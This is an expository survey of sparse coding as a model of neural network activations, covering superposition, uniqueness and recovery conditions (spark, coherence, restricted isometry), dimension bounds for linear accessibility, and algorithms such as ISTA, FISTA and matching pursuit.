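# Sparse Coding as a Model of Neural Network Activations

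## The model: an activation as a short nonnegative sum of feature directions

Sparse coding describes each item in a dataset as a sum of a few elements from a large stock. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers developed it for images and other signals, and researchers who study artificial neural networks now apply it to activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Sparse coding underlies much of interpretability research, the attempt to find out what a network has learned and how it arrives at its answers. If the model holds, each activation breaks down into a few properties of the input, each present to some degree.

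Each layer of a network produces d numbers for each input, or, in a language model, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Together these numbers are the activation, written x. In large language models, d is in the thousands. Each number is the output of one neuron. Some neurons in image classifiers can be interpreted individually, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The sparse-coding model attaches meaning to directions in the d-dimensional space, which need not line up with any neuron.

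A feature is a property of the input whose strength is a single number. To each feature belongs one feature direction, or atom, which is a vector of length 1 in activation space. (Without a fixed length one could double the vector, halve its weight and change nothing.) The m feature directions, set side by side as columns, form the dictionary D, a matrix with d rows and m columns, and m usually exceeds d. The code z is a list of m weights, one for each feature. Its support is the set of features whose weights are not zero. In these terms the model is

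x ≈ Dz = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + zₘDₘ, where no weight zⱼ is negative and at most k of the weights differ from zero.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates the idea with a newspaper headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal in a Wimbledon final. The headline's activation would be a sum of directions for tennis, each of the two players, a championship match, a decisive victory and a few other things. Features for cats, algebraic geometry and everything else absent from the headline would have weight zero.

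Authors differ in how strongly they state the formula. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, state that it holds to a good approximation for every activation the network can produce. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, require a short sum only for a typical activation. Peng and colleagues assume exact equality for every input, which makes theorems easier to prove, though nobody expects a trained network to satisfy it exactly. The approximate versions don't specify how much error is allowed, so anyone who tests them has to choose a limit.

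### Linearity, nonnegativity and sparsity

The formula combines three claims that can fail separately. Deng and colleagues, for instance, treat linearity and sparsity as two distinct hypotheses.

Linearity is the claim that features add. Each feature has one direction, the same for all inputs, and doubling its strength doubles its contribution without changing that direction. This excludes features whose direction depends on which other features are present, and quantities that the network encodes as a position along a curve. The claim covers only the step from features to activation. Elhage and colleagues stress that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. The claim also doesn't cover reading the features back out of x. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear access, and a network can have one without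 the other.

Linearity alone excludes very little. Any d linearly independent directions can express every x exactly as a weighted sum, so a researcher who chooses the features afterwards can always find a linear description. The claim becomes substantive when researchers specify the features in advance or place further restrictions on the weights.

Nonnegativity of the coefficients is one such condition. A coefficient measures how much of a feature is present, and that amount can't be negative: a text can mention tennis briefly, at length, or not at all. In *Non-negative sparse coding* (2002), Hoyer argued more generally that features that cancel one another by subtraction do not behave like parts that make up a whole. Hoyer also required the data and the dictionary to be nonnegative. Of these three constraints, the activation model keeps only the one on the coefficients, so an atom may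 have negative coordinates and two atoms may point in opposite directions. Two features that are both present can therefore still cancel in x.

Requiring nonnegative weights is formally a minor restriction, because if the dictionary also includes the negative of every atom, any signed code can be rewritten as a nonnegative code with the same number of nonzero weights. A quantity with two poles then counts as two features, such as positive sentiment and negative sentiment, which is awkward when the quantity really is signed.

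Sparsity is the claim that each activation uses only a few features, which excludes activations that need many at once, however large the dictionary. Ivanitskiy and colleagues state that k is far smaller than d, d is far smaller than m, and m is far smaller than the number of possible supports. With m = 10,000 and k = 20, there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 features, so short codes still allow an enormous variety of activations. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states a weaker condition, that k is far smaller than the size of the dictionary. For example, a code with 1,000 nonzero weights out of 100,000 is 99 percent zeros, but in a space of 1,000 dimensions, a limit of k = 1,000 may not exclude any activations.

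### Three directions in a plane

A case with d = 2 and m = 3 shows why. The unit vectors D₁ = (1, 0), D₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and D₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2) point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and sum to zero.

With k = 1, every activation must lie on one of three rays from the origin. Almost all of the plane lies off these rays, so measured activations could easily refute the model.

With k = 2, the claim is true of every point in the plane. The rays cut the plane into three wedges, and any point in a wedge is a nonnegative sum of the two vectors along its edges. In d dimensions, if every point is a nonnegative sum of the atoms, then by Carathéodory's theorem every point is also a nonnegative sum of at most d of them. A model with k = d would then fit any data, including pure noise. Setting k slightly below d rules out little more, because the fit need only be approximate, and dropping the smallest of a thousand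 weights usually changes the sum very little, so the model is a substantive claim about the data only when k is well below d.

The size of the dictionary also matters. If the plane held 36 evenly spaced directions instead of three, every activation would lie within 5 degrees of one of them, and even k = 1 would reproduce it with an error of at most 9 percent of its length. In a space of a thousand dimensions, covering all directions this closely would take an astronomically large dictionary, so a small k is less likely to result from dictionary size alone. Still, a value of k is hard to interpret without d, m and the reconstruction error.

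Requiring nonnegative weights can remove ambiguity about which features are present, as the same three vectors show. Let x = 2D₁ + D₂, which is the point (3/2, √3/2). Because the three vectors sum to zero, adding the same number to all three weights doesn't change x. The codes (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2) therefore all describe x, each using a different pair of features. A typical point in the plane has three such two-feature codes, but only one has no negative weights, here (2, 1, 0). Subtracting the smallest weight from all three weights in either of the other codes gives this one.

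Nonnegativity alone would not make the code unique either. With k = 3, the codes (3, 2, 1), (4, 3, 2) and infinitely many others are also admissible. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by letting the three vectors stand for red, green and blue. A dark red with weights (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with weights (1, 2/3, 2/3) then give the same point in the plane. Setting k = 2 removes the ambiguity by assuming that colours such as salmon and white do not occur in the inputs. If salmon does occur, the model with k = 2 describes it as dark red and still fits perfectly. For larger dictionaries, theorems give conditions on k and on the overlap between atoms under which a sparse code is unique.

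This example also shows that features can be represented linearly without being linearly accessible. The dot product of x with a feature's direction is a simple linear measure of how much of that feature x contains. For x = 2D₁ + D₂, the three dot products are 3/2, 0 and −3/2. The second is zero even though the second feature has weight 1, because the first feature's contribution cancels it exactly. The code can still be recovered, but this takes a nonlinear procedure, such as checking which wedge contains the point.

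### Superposition

The three-vector dictionary is a small example of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all orthogonal. A d-dimensional space has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks make use of this. The drawback is interference, in which an active feature slightly changes the dot products for other features. If features are rarely active, they rarely interfere, and the network can filter out most of the remaining interference with a nonlinear operation.

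Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in small artificial networks trained on artificial data. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and then reconstruct them using a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. The opposed pairs work only because the features are nonnegative, so a positive amount of one can't be confused with a negative amount of the other. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks.

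A later survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), tightens the definition by requiring that the directions overlap and that some decoder of a specified type recovers each feature to a stated tolerance. The type of decoder makes a large difference. When two features are stored in one dimension, a decoder with a ReLU recovers nearly all of their variance as they become rarer, while no linear decoder recovers more than half.

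Shi and colleagues also distinguish superposition from polysemantic neurons, which people often cite as evidence for it. If a set of orthogonal feature directions is rotated away from the neuron axes, every neuron responds to several features even though no two directions overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and notes that dictionary methods can find interpretable features without it. Sparse coding does not require superposition, since an activation could be a short sum of features from a dictionary with m no larger than d. But researchers normally use the model with m much larger than d, which implies superposition.

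### What the number k refers to

Papers use the letter k, or the word "sparsity", for several different quantities, and comparing one with another leads to mistakes.

The model allows a code to use at most k features. Peng and colleagues therefore define k as the largest number of features that any input needs, so a single very complicated input is enough to raise it.

A TopK method scores every feature, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero, so k is in effect an exact count. A one-word reply and a dense legal sentence both receive k features, or very nearly. In *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018) used one method that bounded the number of nonzero weights and another that kept a fixed number of the largest. They named the fixed count as a drawback of the second method.

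L0 is the number of nonzero weights a fitted method uses for each input, and papers usually report its average over many inputs. An average of 20 could mean 20 features on every input, or 5 on most inputs and 200 on a few. L0 also counts a weight of 0.001 the same as a weight of 10. Theoretical work in which each of m features is active at random with probability p similarly fixes only the average number of active features, which is mp. With m = 10,000 and p = 0.002, the average is 20, and counts of 15 or 25 on a particular input are ordinary.

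Many methods contain no k at all. They choose the code that minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights,

‖x − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|),

and the number of nonzero weights comes out as a by-product of λ, the price per unit of weight. The same λ can give very different counts on different data. Multiplying all activations by 10, for example, has the same effect on the support as dividing λ by 10, which usually lets more features in.

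Early work on word vectors shows how much such a count can differ from the model's k. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers that an algorithm learns for a word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, tuned their penalty so that at least 90 percent of the weights were zero. For one set of vectors with d = 300, they used 3,000 atoms and obtained 91 percent zeros, which leaves about 270 nonzero weights per word. For another set with d = 48, they used 960 atoms and obtained 93 percent zeros, which leaves about 67 nonzero weights per word, more than the number of dimensions. Despite their high percentage of zeros, these codes are not sparse relative to d, so their good reconstruction of the vectors is no evidence for a model with small k.

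### From image patches to transformers

Sparse coding came to this literature from the study of vision. Olshausen and Field conjectured in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996) that any natural image is a combination of a small number of descriptors from a large set. They trained a dictionary of 192 atoms on 16 by 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. Most of the atoms came out as small, localised, oriented patterns, much like those that cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to. The weights could be negative, and sparsity was controlled by a penalty instead of a fixed k. When they ran the algorithm on artificial images built from known components, it recovered those components.

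Hoyer's 2002 paper added nonnegative weights to sparse coding and showed that nonnegativity alone can fail to recover the underlying features. In its main experiment, each image was 3 by 3 pixels and was a nonnegative sum of a few of ten shapes (six single bars and four double bars). Nonnegative sparse coding found all ten shapes, but a method with the nonnegativity constraint and no sparsity penalty never did, however many atoms it used. The six single bars are enough to reproduce every image exactly, because a double bar is the sum of two single bars, so only a preference for short codes gives a reason to include the double bars.

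Sparse coding was next applied to word vectors. The sparse codes of Faruqui and colleagues scored an average of 4.2 points higher than the original vectors over a set of language tasks. In a test of interpretability, people saw four words that ranked high on one coordinate, together with one intruder. They identified the intruder 71 percent of the time with the sparse codes and 57 percent with the original vectors. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, used far shorter codes, with at most 5 of about 2,000 atoms per word. They also explained why one might expect sums. Under a simple statistical model of text, they proved that the vector of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is approximately a weighted average of the vectors its separate senses would have had, where each weight is that sense's share of the word's occurrences.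 Shares cannot be negative, so the proof implies that the weights are nonnegative. They also noted that sparse coding with k = 1 is ordinary clustering, in which each vector belongs to a single group.

Unlike a word vector, which is the same in every sentence, a network's activation depends on the whole input. Trifonov and colleagues, who credit Goh with similar work on image networks in 2016, applied sparse coding to a recurrent network that compresses a sentence into 500 numbers and then reconstructs it. They used k-SVD, an algorithm that alternates between finding codes with at most k nonzero weights and updating the atoms, with 2,000 atoms, signed weights and k between 15 and 100. They judged each feature by how similar in meaning the ten sentences with its largest weights were, with higher scores being better. On image captions, k = 15 scored −2.86, the 500 raw coordinates −3.00 and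 random pairs of sentences −3.12. At k = 100 the score was −3.08, worse than the raw coordinates. On lines from films, k-SVD did not beat the raw coordinates at any k they tried. These results support the model weakly at best, though the network was small by later standards.

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues (2021) applied the model, in essentially the form given above, to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They fitted one dictionary with nonnegative codes to the activations of all 12 layers of BERT, a language model from Google. One atom tracked the word "left" in the sense of departing. In the lowest layer its weight did not distinguish this sense from the others, but by layer 4 it separated them almost completely. A classifier that used only this weight decided whether "left" was a verb with an F1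 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5 percent, compared with 96.3 percent for a version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech. This is a single example chosen as an illustration, but it is a quantitative check against labels that people had assigned independently.

Yun and colleagues solved a separate optimisation problem for each activation, which takes a lot of computation for the billions of activations that a large language model produces. From 2023 on, most researchers instead fitted the sparse coding model with sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary together with an encoder that predicts each activation's code in a single pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that this code may be worse than the one optimisation would find.

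## How k decides whether a code can be recovered

A researcher who knows the dictionary D can recover the features in an activation x only if x has a single short code. If two different sets of features produce the same x, no method can determine from x which set the input contained. Whether this happens depends on k, the sizes d and m, and how much the feature directions overlap. Computing the code and finding the dictionary are further problems.

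### When two codes give the same activation

Assume for now that x = Dz holds exactly and that weights may have either sign. If two different codes z and z′, each with at most k nonzero weights, give the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, some set of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent, meaning that a combination of them with nonzero weights sums to zero. Conversely, given such a combination, moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation gives two codes for the same activation, each with at most k nonzero weights. Every k-sparse code is therefore unique exactly when no 2k atoms are linearly dependent.

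The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, so the condition is that the spark exceeds 2k. Of the three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, any two are independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3 and only k = 1 meets the condition. This is why a typical point in the plane had three different two-feature codes when the weights could be negative.

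Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the condition can hold only if k is at most d/2. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* applies the same condition in biology and treats it as a reasonable assumption whenever d is at least 2k. Random directions satisfy it up to this limit for any m, because any d of them are linearly independent with probability 1. With d = 4,096 and a million random directions, codes of up to 2,048 features would be unique.

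That figure has little practical use. Finding the shortest code for a given x is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Independent atoms can also be nearly dependent, and then two quite different codes give activations that differ by less than the error the model allows. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, makes a related comparison with computer memory. A memory could store a k-sparse code in a number of values proportional to k by listing each weight with the index of its feature, but a small error in an index would replace one feature with an unrelated one. Because the sparse coding model holds only approximately, different codes must give clearly different activations.

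### Overlap between directions

The spark is also usually intractable to compute. Mutual coherence, written μ, is much easier. *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* defines it as the largest absolute cosine between two different columns, which for atoms of length 1 is the largest absolute dot product. It is 0 for orthogonal atoms and 1 if two atoms are identical or opposite. Codes are unique whenever

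k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

The bound comes from the 2k-by-2k matrix of dot products between any 2k atoms. Its diagonal entries are 1, and each row has 2k − 1 other entries of size at most μ. If (2k − 1)μ is less than 1, each diagonal entry is larger than the combined size of the other entries in its row. Such a matrix is invertible, so the atoms are independent. Rearranging the inequality gives the bound. For the three directions in the plane, μ = ½, so k must be below 1.5, which agrees with the spark.

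The coherence guarantee is weak for large dictionaries. The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, is μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))). When m is much larger than d, the right side is about 1/√d, so coherence can guarantee uniqueness only up to about k = ½√d. With d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, even an ideal arrangement of atoms would have μ = 0.0156 and a guarantee up to k = 32. Random directions have μ of about 0.11, which lowers the guarantee to about k = 5.

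The spark condition guaranteed unique codes for the same random directions up to k = 2,048. The coherence bound stops at a much smaller k because it allows for the worst case, in which all 2k − 1 overlaps are as large as the largest one and add up without cancelling. Shi and colleagues point out that the limit of order √d comes from this method of proof, and that stronger properties of a dictionary can guarantee recovery at larger k.

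### Restricted isometry and compressed sensing

The most widely used of these properties is restricted isometry. A dictionary has it at order s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s nonzero weights. In words, multiplying by D roughly preserves the length of any sparse vector, although it shortens some dense vectors to zero.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains why the useful order is s = 2k. The difference between two k-sparse codes has at most 2k nonzero weights, so the inequality applies to it. If δ is below 1, two different k-sparse codes can't give the same activation. If two k-sparse codes both reproduce x to within a distance η, their reconstructions lie within 2η of each other. By the same inequality, the codes then differ by at most 2η/√(1 − δ), which is about 2.6η when δ = 0.4.

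A smaller δ makes the code easy to find as well. According to a 2008 theorem by Candès, which Vompa cites, if δ at order 2k is below √2 − 1 (about 0.41), the correct k-sparse code is the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights among all codes that reproduce x. Computers can find it efficiently, without searching through supports, and a small error in x causes only a small error in the code.

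Random dictionaries have this property once d is large enough, and a counting argument shows how large. For any particular set of 2k random directions, the probability that D distorts lengths too much shrinks exponentially as d grows. The logarithm of the number of such sets is of order k log(m/k). Once d exceeds a constant multiple of k log(m/k), the failure probabilities of all the sets sum to nearly zero, so a single random dictionary almost certainly works for every k-sparse code. This is the central result of compressed sensing, which Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho developed in the mid-2000s to reconstruct signals from few measurements. Vompa also cites a matching lower bound from 2010, which shows that stable recovery requires d of at least this order.

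The formula shows why k matters much more than m. Doubling d squares the ratio m/k if k is fixed, but only slightly more than doubles the k that the layer can support if m is fixed. A layer can therefore represent a very large number of features while supporting only a few active at once.

A trained network's feature directions are not random, so the result doesn't transfer automatically. Testing restricted isometry directly requires checking every set of 2k atoms, and for m = 1,000,000 and k = 100 there are about 10⁸²⁵ of them. Disproving it can be much easier, because a single pair of atoms can be enough. Suppose two atoms have a dot product of 0.5. Weights of 1 and −1 on this pair form a code with squared length 2, but the resulting vector has squared length 1, so δ is at least 0.5, which violates Candès's condition. Vompa gives "Christmas" and "December" as an example of features that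 often occur together and can have similar directions. A large dictionary probably contains many pairs like this, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to it as stated. Codes that involve such a pair are most at risk, and recovery may still work well for others.

### What nonnegativity adds

Nonnegative weights make ambiguity rarer. If a combination of atoms sums to zero, moving its negative terms to the other side of the equation gives two nonnegative codes for the same activation, one using the atoms from the positive terms and the other using the atoms from the negative terms. Both codes are k-sparse unless one of them uses more than k atoms, so nonnegative k-sparse codes are unique exactly when every combination that sums to zero has more than k positive terms or more than k negative terms.

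For the three directions in the plane, the only such combinations are multiples of (1, 1, 1). Their three terms all have the same sign, so ambiguity is possible at k = 3 but not at k = 2.

*Sparse nonnegative solution of underdetermined linear equations by linear programming* (Donoho and Tanner, 2005) gives a geometric condition for efficient recovery. It uses the polytope (a solid with flat sides) formed by the tips of the atoms and the origin. Minimising the sum of the weights recovers every nonnegative k-sparse code if and only if every k atoms span a face of this polytope. In the example, the polytope is a triangle. Any two atoms span an edge, but all three span the whole triangle, so the condition again holds for k = 2 and fails for k = 3.

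Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky (2008), in *On the Uniqueness of Nonnegative Sparse Solutions to Underdetermined Systems of Equations*, reached a stronger conclusion for the case where all atoms lie strictly on one side of a plane through the origin (a hyperplane in d dimensions). In this case, if x has a sufficiently sparse nonnegative code, it has no other nonnegative code of any length. So any procedure that finds a nonnegative code will find the sparse one, even if the procedure doesn't favor sparsity. How sparse the code must be depends on a measure of coherence, and transforming the system of equations first can improve that measure.

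Without this one-sided condition, some atoms sum to zero when given positive weights, and adding those weights to any code gives another code for the same vector, as with (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1). A dictionary with no negative coordinates satisfies the condition if no atom is zero. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) proves that, for random dictionaries of zeros and ones with d a fixed fraction of m, a nonnegative code is almost always unique as long as k stays below some fixed fraction of m. The allowed k grows at the same rate as in compressed sensing, since log(m/k) is constant when k is a fixed fraction of m.

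Activation dictionaries may well fail the one-sided condition. For example, the opposed pairs and pentagons in the networks of Elhage and colleagues surround the origin. For dictionaries like these, nonnegativity helps only when combined with a limit on k or a preference for small weights.

### Linear representation and linear accessibility

The guarantees so far allow any decoding procedure. A network's next layer is much more limited, since each of its neurons applies a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the coordinates of x. Researchers often use an even simpler method, a linear probe, which estimates a feature's strength as the dot product of x with one fixed vector. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (February 2026), Garg, Kleinberg and Peng work out how many dimensions this method requires.

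For them, linear representation is just the equation x = Dz, while linear accessibility also requires a probe vector bᵢ for each feature i such that

|bᵢ·x − zᵢ| < ε

for every k-sparse code with weights between −1 and 1. The same probe must work for all of these codes. The probe may point in a different direction from the atom Dᵢ, and the question is how large d must be for some choice of atoms and probes to succeed.

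Substituting x = Dz shows what can go wrong:

bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·Dᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·Dⱼ) over all other features j.

The first term should be close to zᵢ, so bᵢ·Dᵢ must be close to 1. The remaining terms are interference. At most k of them are nonzero on any input, and which ones are nonzero depends on the input.

Garg and colleagues prove that d of order k² log m is enough. They use each atom as its own probe and choose the atoms so that every overlap is below ε/k. The interference from k features then stays below k × ε/k = ε, even if all of it has the same sign. They get such atoms by setting each coordinate to +1/√d or −1/√d at random. The probability that two of these vectors overlap by more than μ is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2), and there are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so all the overlaps are small once d is a few times (log m)/μ². With μ = ε/k, this becomes a few times k²(log m)/ε², which is of order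 k² log m for fixed ε.

They also prove a lower bound on d, of order (k²/log k) log(m/k). The proof considers the m-by-m table of dot products bᵢ·Dⱼ between probes and atoms. Showing that some atoms overlap would not be enough, because well-chosen probes can compensate. The table's diagonal entries are close to 1. Its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d, because the probes and atoms are vectors in d dimensions. A theorem Alon published in 2003 states that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, the table must therefore contain a large off-diagonal entry, of at least ε/k.

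A single large entry doesn't prevent recovery, since one feature alone may contribute only ε/k to the error. The proof therefore needs one probe that many features disturb. Garg and colleagues apply Alon's theorem to every subset of m/(4k + 1) features and conclude that each subset contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a classical result about graphs, then implies that there are many interfering pairs, so for some feature i, at least 2k other features each disturb its probe by ε/k or more. At least k of these disturb it in the same direction. If an input contains exactly those k features at full strength, and not feature i, the reading for feature i exceeds the permitted error.

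The bound still holds if weights must be nonnegative, because all the inputs in this argument already have nonnegative weights. Garg and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for features that are either present or absent, where the probe only has to give a higher reading when the feature is present. Applying a threshold, a bias and a ReLU, or any other increasing function to the reading therefore doesn't reduce the order of d.

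The theorem allows some surprising geometry. Garg and colleagues construct dictionaries in which all the atoms point in nearly the same direction and each probe is nearly orthogonal to its own atom, yet every feature is linearly accessible. They start from nearly orthogonal vectors, then add one large shared vector to all the atoms and a different one to all the probes. The shared vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other and to everything else, so they barely affect the readings. Linear access depends on each probe being nearly orthogonal to the other features' atoms. If the atoms and probes all have length close to 1, these arrangements are impossible, because each probe must then nearly coincide with its atom and different atoms must be nearly orthogonal.

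### The capacity of a layer with a million features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare the two kinds of decoding for m = 1,000,000 features, of which k = 100 are active at once. They calculate that nonlinear recovery requires about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical transformer width of 4,096 lies between the two. The same formulas, with natural logarithms, give very different results for other values of k.

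| k | Nonlinear recovery: k log(m/k) | Linear reading, lower bound: (k²/log k) log(m/k) | Linear reading, sufficient: k² log m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 216 | 1,445 | 5,526 |
| 100 | 921 | 20,000 | 138,155 |
| 300 | 2,434 | 128,000 | 1,243,000 |

Raising k from 20 to 300 multiplies the estimated number of dimensions needed for nonlinear recovery by 11 and the number needed for linear reading by 89. Taken literally, the formulas imply that a layer of 4,096 dimensions could hold codes with k up to about 545 for nonlinear recovery, but only about 38 for linear reading.

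The figures in the table show how the number of dimensions required grows with k. They are not thresholds for any real model, because each theorem includes an unknown or unstated constant, which the table sets to one. The last column shows how much a constant can matter. With ε = 0.5 and k = 100, the random construction of Garg and colleagues needs about 2.3 million dimensions with the constants from their proof included, which is more than the one million needed to give every feature its own dimension.

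The figure of 20,000 has a further weakness, because the lower bound holds only when ε is greater than k^1.5 × √5/√m. For a million features and k = 100, ε must exceed 2.24, but always guessing zero is never wrong by more than 1. At k = 300, ε must exceed 11.6. The theorem covers a useful case only at k = 20, where the condition is ε > 0.2. For the theorem to apply at k = 100 and ε = 0.5, the dictionary would need more than 20 million features. The theorem for present-or-absent features states a milder condition, k < √m, but its proof uses Alon's result in the same way and requires m to exceed about 4k³, or 4 million for k = 100. Garg and colleagues regard their condition as unimportant because they are mainly interested in k of order log m, which is about 14 here.

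### Typical inputs

The lower bound also concerns the worst input. It takes a single harmful combination of k features to violate linear accessibility, even if that combination never occurs in text. Vompa's paper replies to this point with a bound for typical cases. It fixes the set of active features, draws the atoms at random, uses each atom as its own probe and asks how often any reading is wrong by ε or more. Without noise, the failure probability is at most p if

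d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/p).

The requirement now grows with k instead of k², because random interference largely cancels. Each active feature with weight 1 adds a positive or negative amount of typical size 1/√d to a reading. The sum of k of these amounts typically has size √(k/d), but in the worst case they all have the same sign and the sum has size k/√d.

This bound has explicit constants, and for a million features, ε = 0.5 and a failure probability of 1 percent, it gives about 3,060 dimensions at k = 20, 15,300 at k = 100 and 45,900 at k = 300. By this standard, a layer of 4,096 dimensions is wide enough for k = 20 but far too narrow for k = 100. Vompa tested smaller sizes, running 40,000 trials for each of many combinations of k from 2 to 24 and d from 64 to 512. A Gaussian estimate of the failure rate came close to the observed rate as failures became rare.

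The same Gaussian estimate gives the approximate size of individual readings in 4,096 dimensions when every active feature has weight 1. At k = 20, a typical absent feature has a reading about 0.07 above or below zero, and the highest reading among a million absent features is about 0.34. Present features have readings close to 1, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups. At k = 100, the highest reading of an absent feature is about 0.76, which is above the readings of the weakest present features. At k = 300, it is about 1.3, which is above the typical reading of a present feature.

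These results assume that features have random directions, unrelated to which features occur together. In a real network, training might make recovery easier by separating features that often occur together, which would reduce interference on ordinary inputs, or harder by giving them similar directions, as in the Christmas example. Vompa describes the connection to language models as speculative.

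Whether features count as linearly accessible also depends on how one measures error. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* limits the absolute error of each reading, while *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) requires a linear decoder to explain nearly all of a feature's variance. Linear decoders cannot meet the second standard for the whole of a large dictionary. Shi and colleagues show, again from the limited rank of the table of dot products, that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, linear decoders explain on average at most a fraction d/m of their variance. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that limit is 0.4 percent, however sparse the codes are.

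In the example with k = 20, a threshold separates the readings perfectly, yet they still do very badly on this measure. If all features are equally common, each is present in one input out of 50,000, so its variance is about 0.00002. An error of 0.07 on nearly every input has a mean square of about 0.005, roughly 250 times the variance. Setting all readings below 0.5 to zero removes nearly all of this error. A simple nonlinearity can therefore greatly improve a code's average accuracy, though it does not change the order of d needed to tell present features from absent ones on every input.

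## How sparse coding and sparse autoencoders compute a code

The conditions in the previous section determine whether an activation has a single short code, but they do not provide a way to compute it. Sparse coding finds the code by solving an optimisation problem for each activation, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) predicts it in one pass.

### Solving for each activation

For a fixed dictionary D, searching through all supports of size k takes far too long. Most methods therefore minimise the penalised objective from the first section. With a factor ½ that only simplifies the formulas, it is

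½‖x − Dz‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ), with no weight negative.

Minimising this objective is called the L1 problem, after the L1 norm, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global one, and a method that keeps reducing the objective can't get stuck at a worse code.

The standard method is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, which Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol published in 2004 in *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*. It starts from z = 0 and repeats the update

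z ← max(0, z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz) − ηλ).

The update is a gradient step on the squared error, followed by a nonnegative soft threshold. The gradient step uses the residual x − Dz, which is the part of x that the current code doesn't reconstruct. Multiplying the residual by Dᵀ gives its dot product with every atom. The step raises a feature's weight if its atom's dot product is positive and lowers it if the dot product is negative. The threshold then subtracts ηλ from every weight and replaces negative results with zero. A feature with weight zero therefore enters the code only if its atom's dot product with the residual exceeds λ. The method converges if the step size η is at most 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD.

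As an example, let the atoms be the three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, with x = D₁ + D₂ and λ = 0.05. Then L = 3/2, so η can be 2/3. The dot products of x with the atoms are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The first update gives the code (0.3, 0.3, 0), the second (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the third about (0.63, 0.63, 0). Each update removes a third of the remaining distance to the solution, (0.9, 0.9, 0).

The solution gives nonzero weights to the right features, but those weights are 0.9 instead of the true value of 1. The penalty causes this shrinkage because slightly smaller weights reduce the penalty by more than they increase the error. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, correct the shrinkage by keeping only the features with nonzero weights and refitting those weights to minimise the squared error without the penalty. In the example, this gives exactly (1, 1, 0).

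ISTA can need many steps. FISTA, a faster version that Beck and Teboulle published in 2009, applies the same update to a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of the latest change. After t steps, the upper bound on the gap between the objective and its minimum shrinks like 1/t for ISTA and like 1/t² for FISTA. FISTA takes about 200 steps to reach an accuracy that might take ISTA 10,000.

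### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit builds the code one atom at a time and needs no penalty. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* sets out the steps for nonnegative codes. The residual starts as x. At each step, the algorithm finds the atom with the largest dot product with the residual, adds that dot product to the atom's weight, and subtracts the same multiple of the atom from the residual. The new residual is orthogonal to the chosen atom, so it is shorter than the old one. After T steps, the code has at most T nonzero weights, because the algorithm can choose the same atom more than once.

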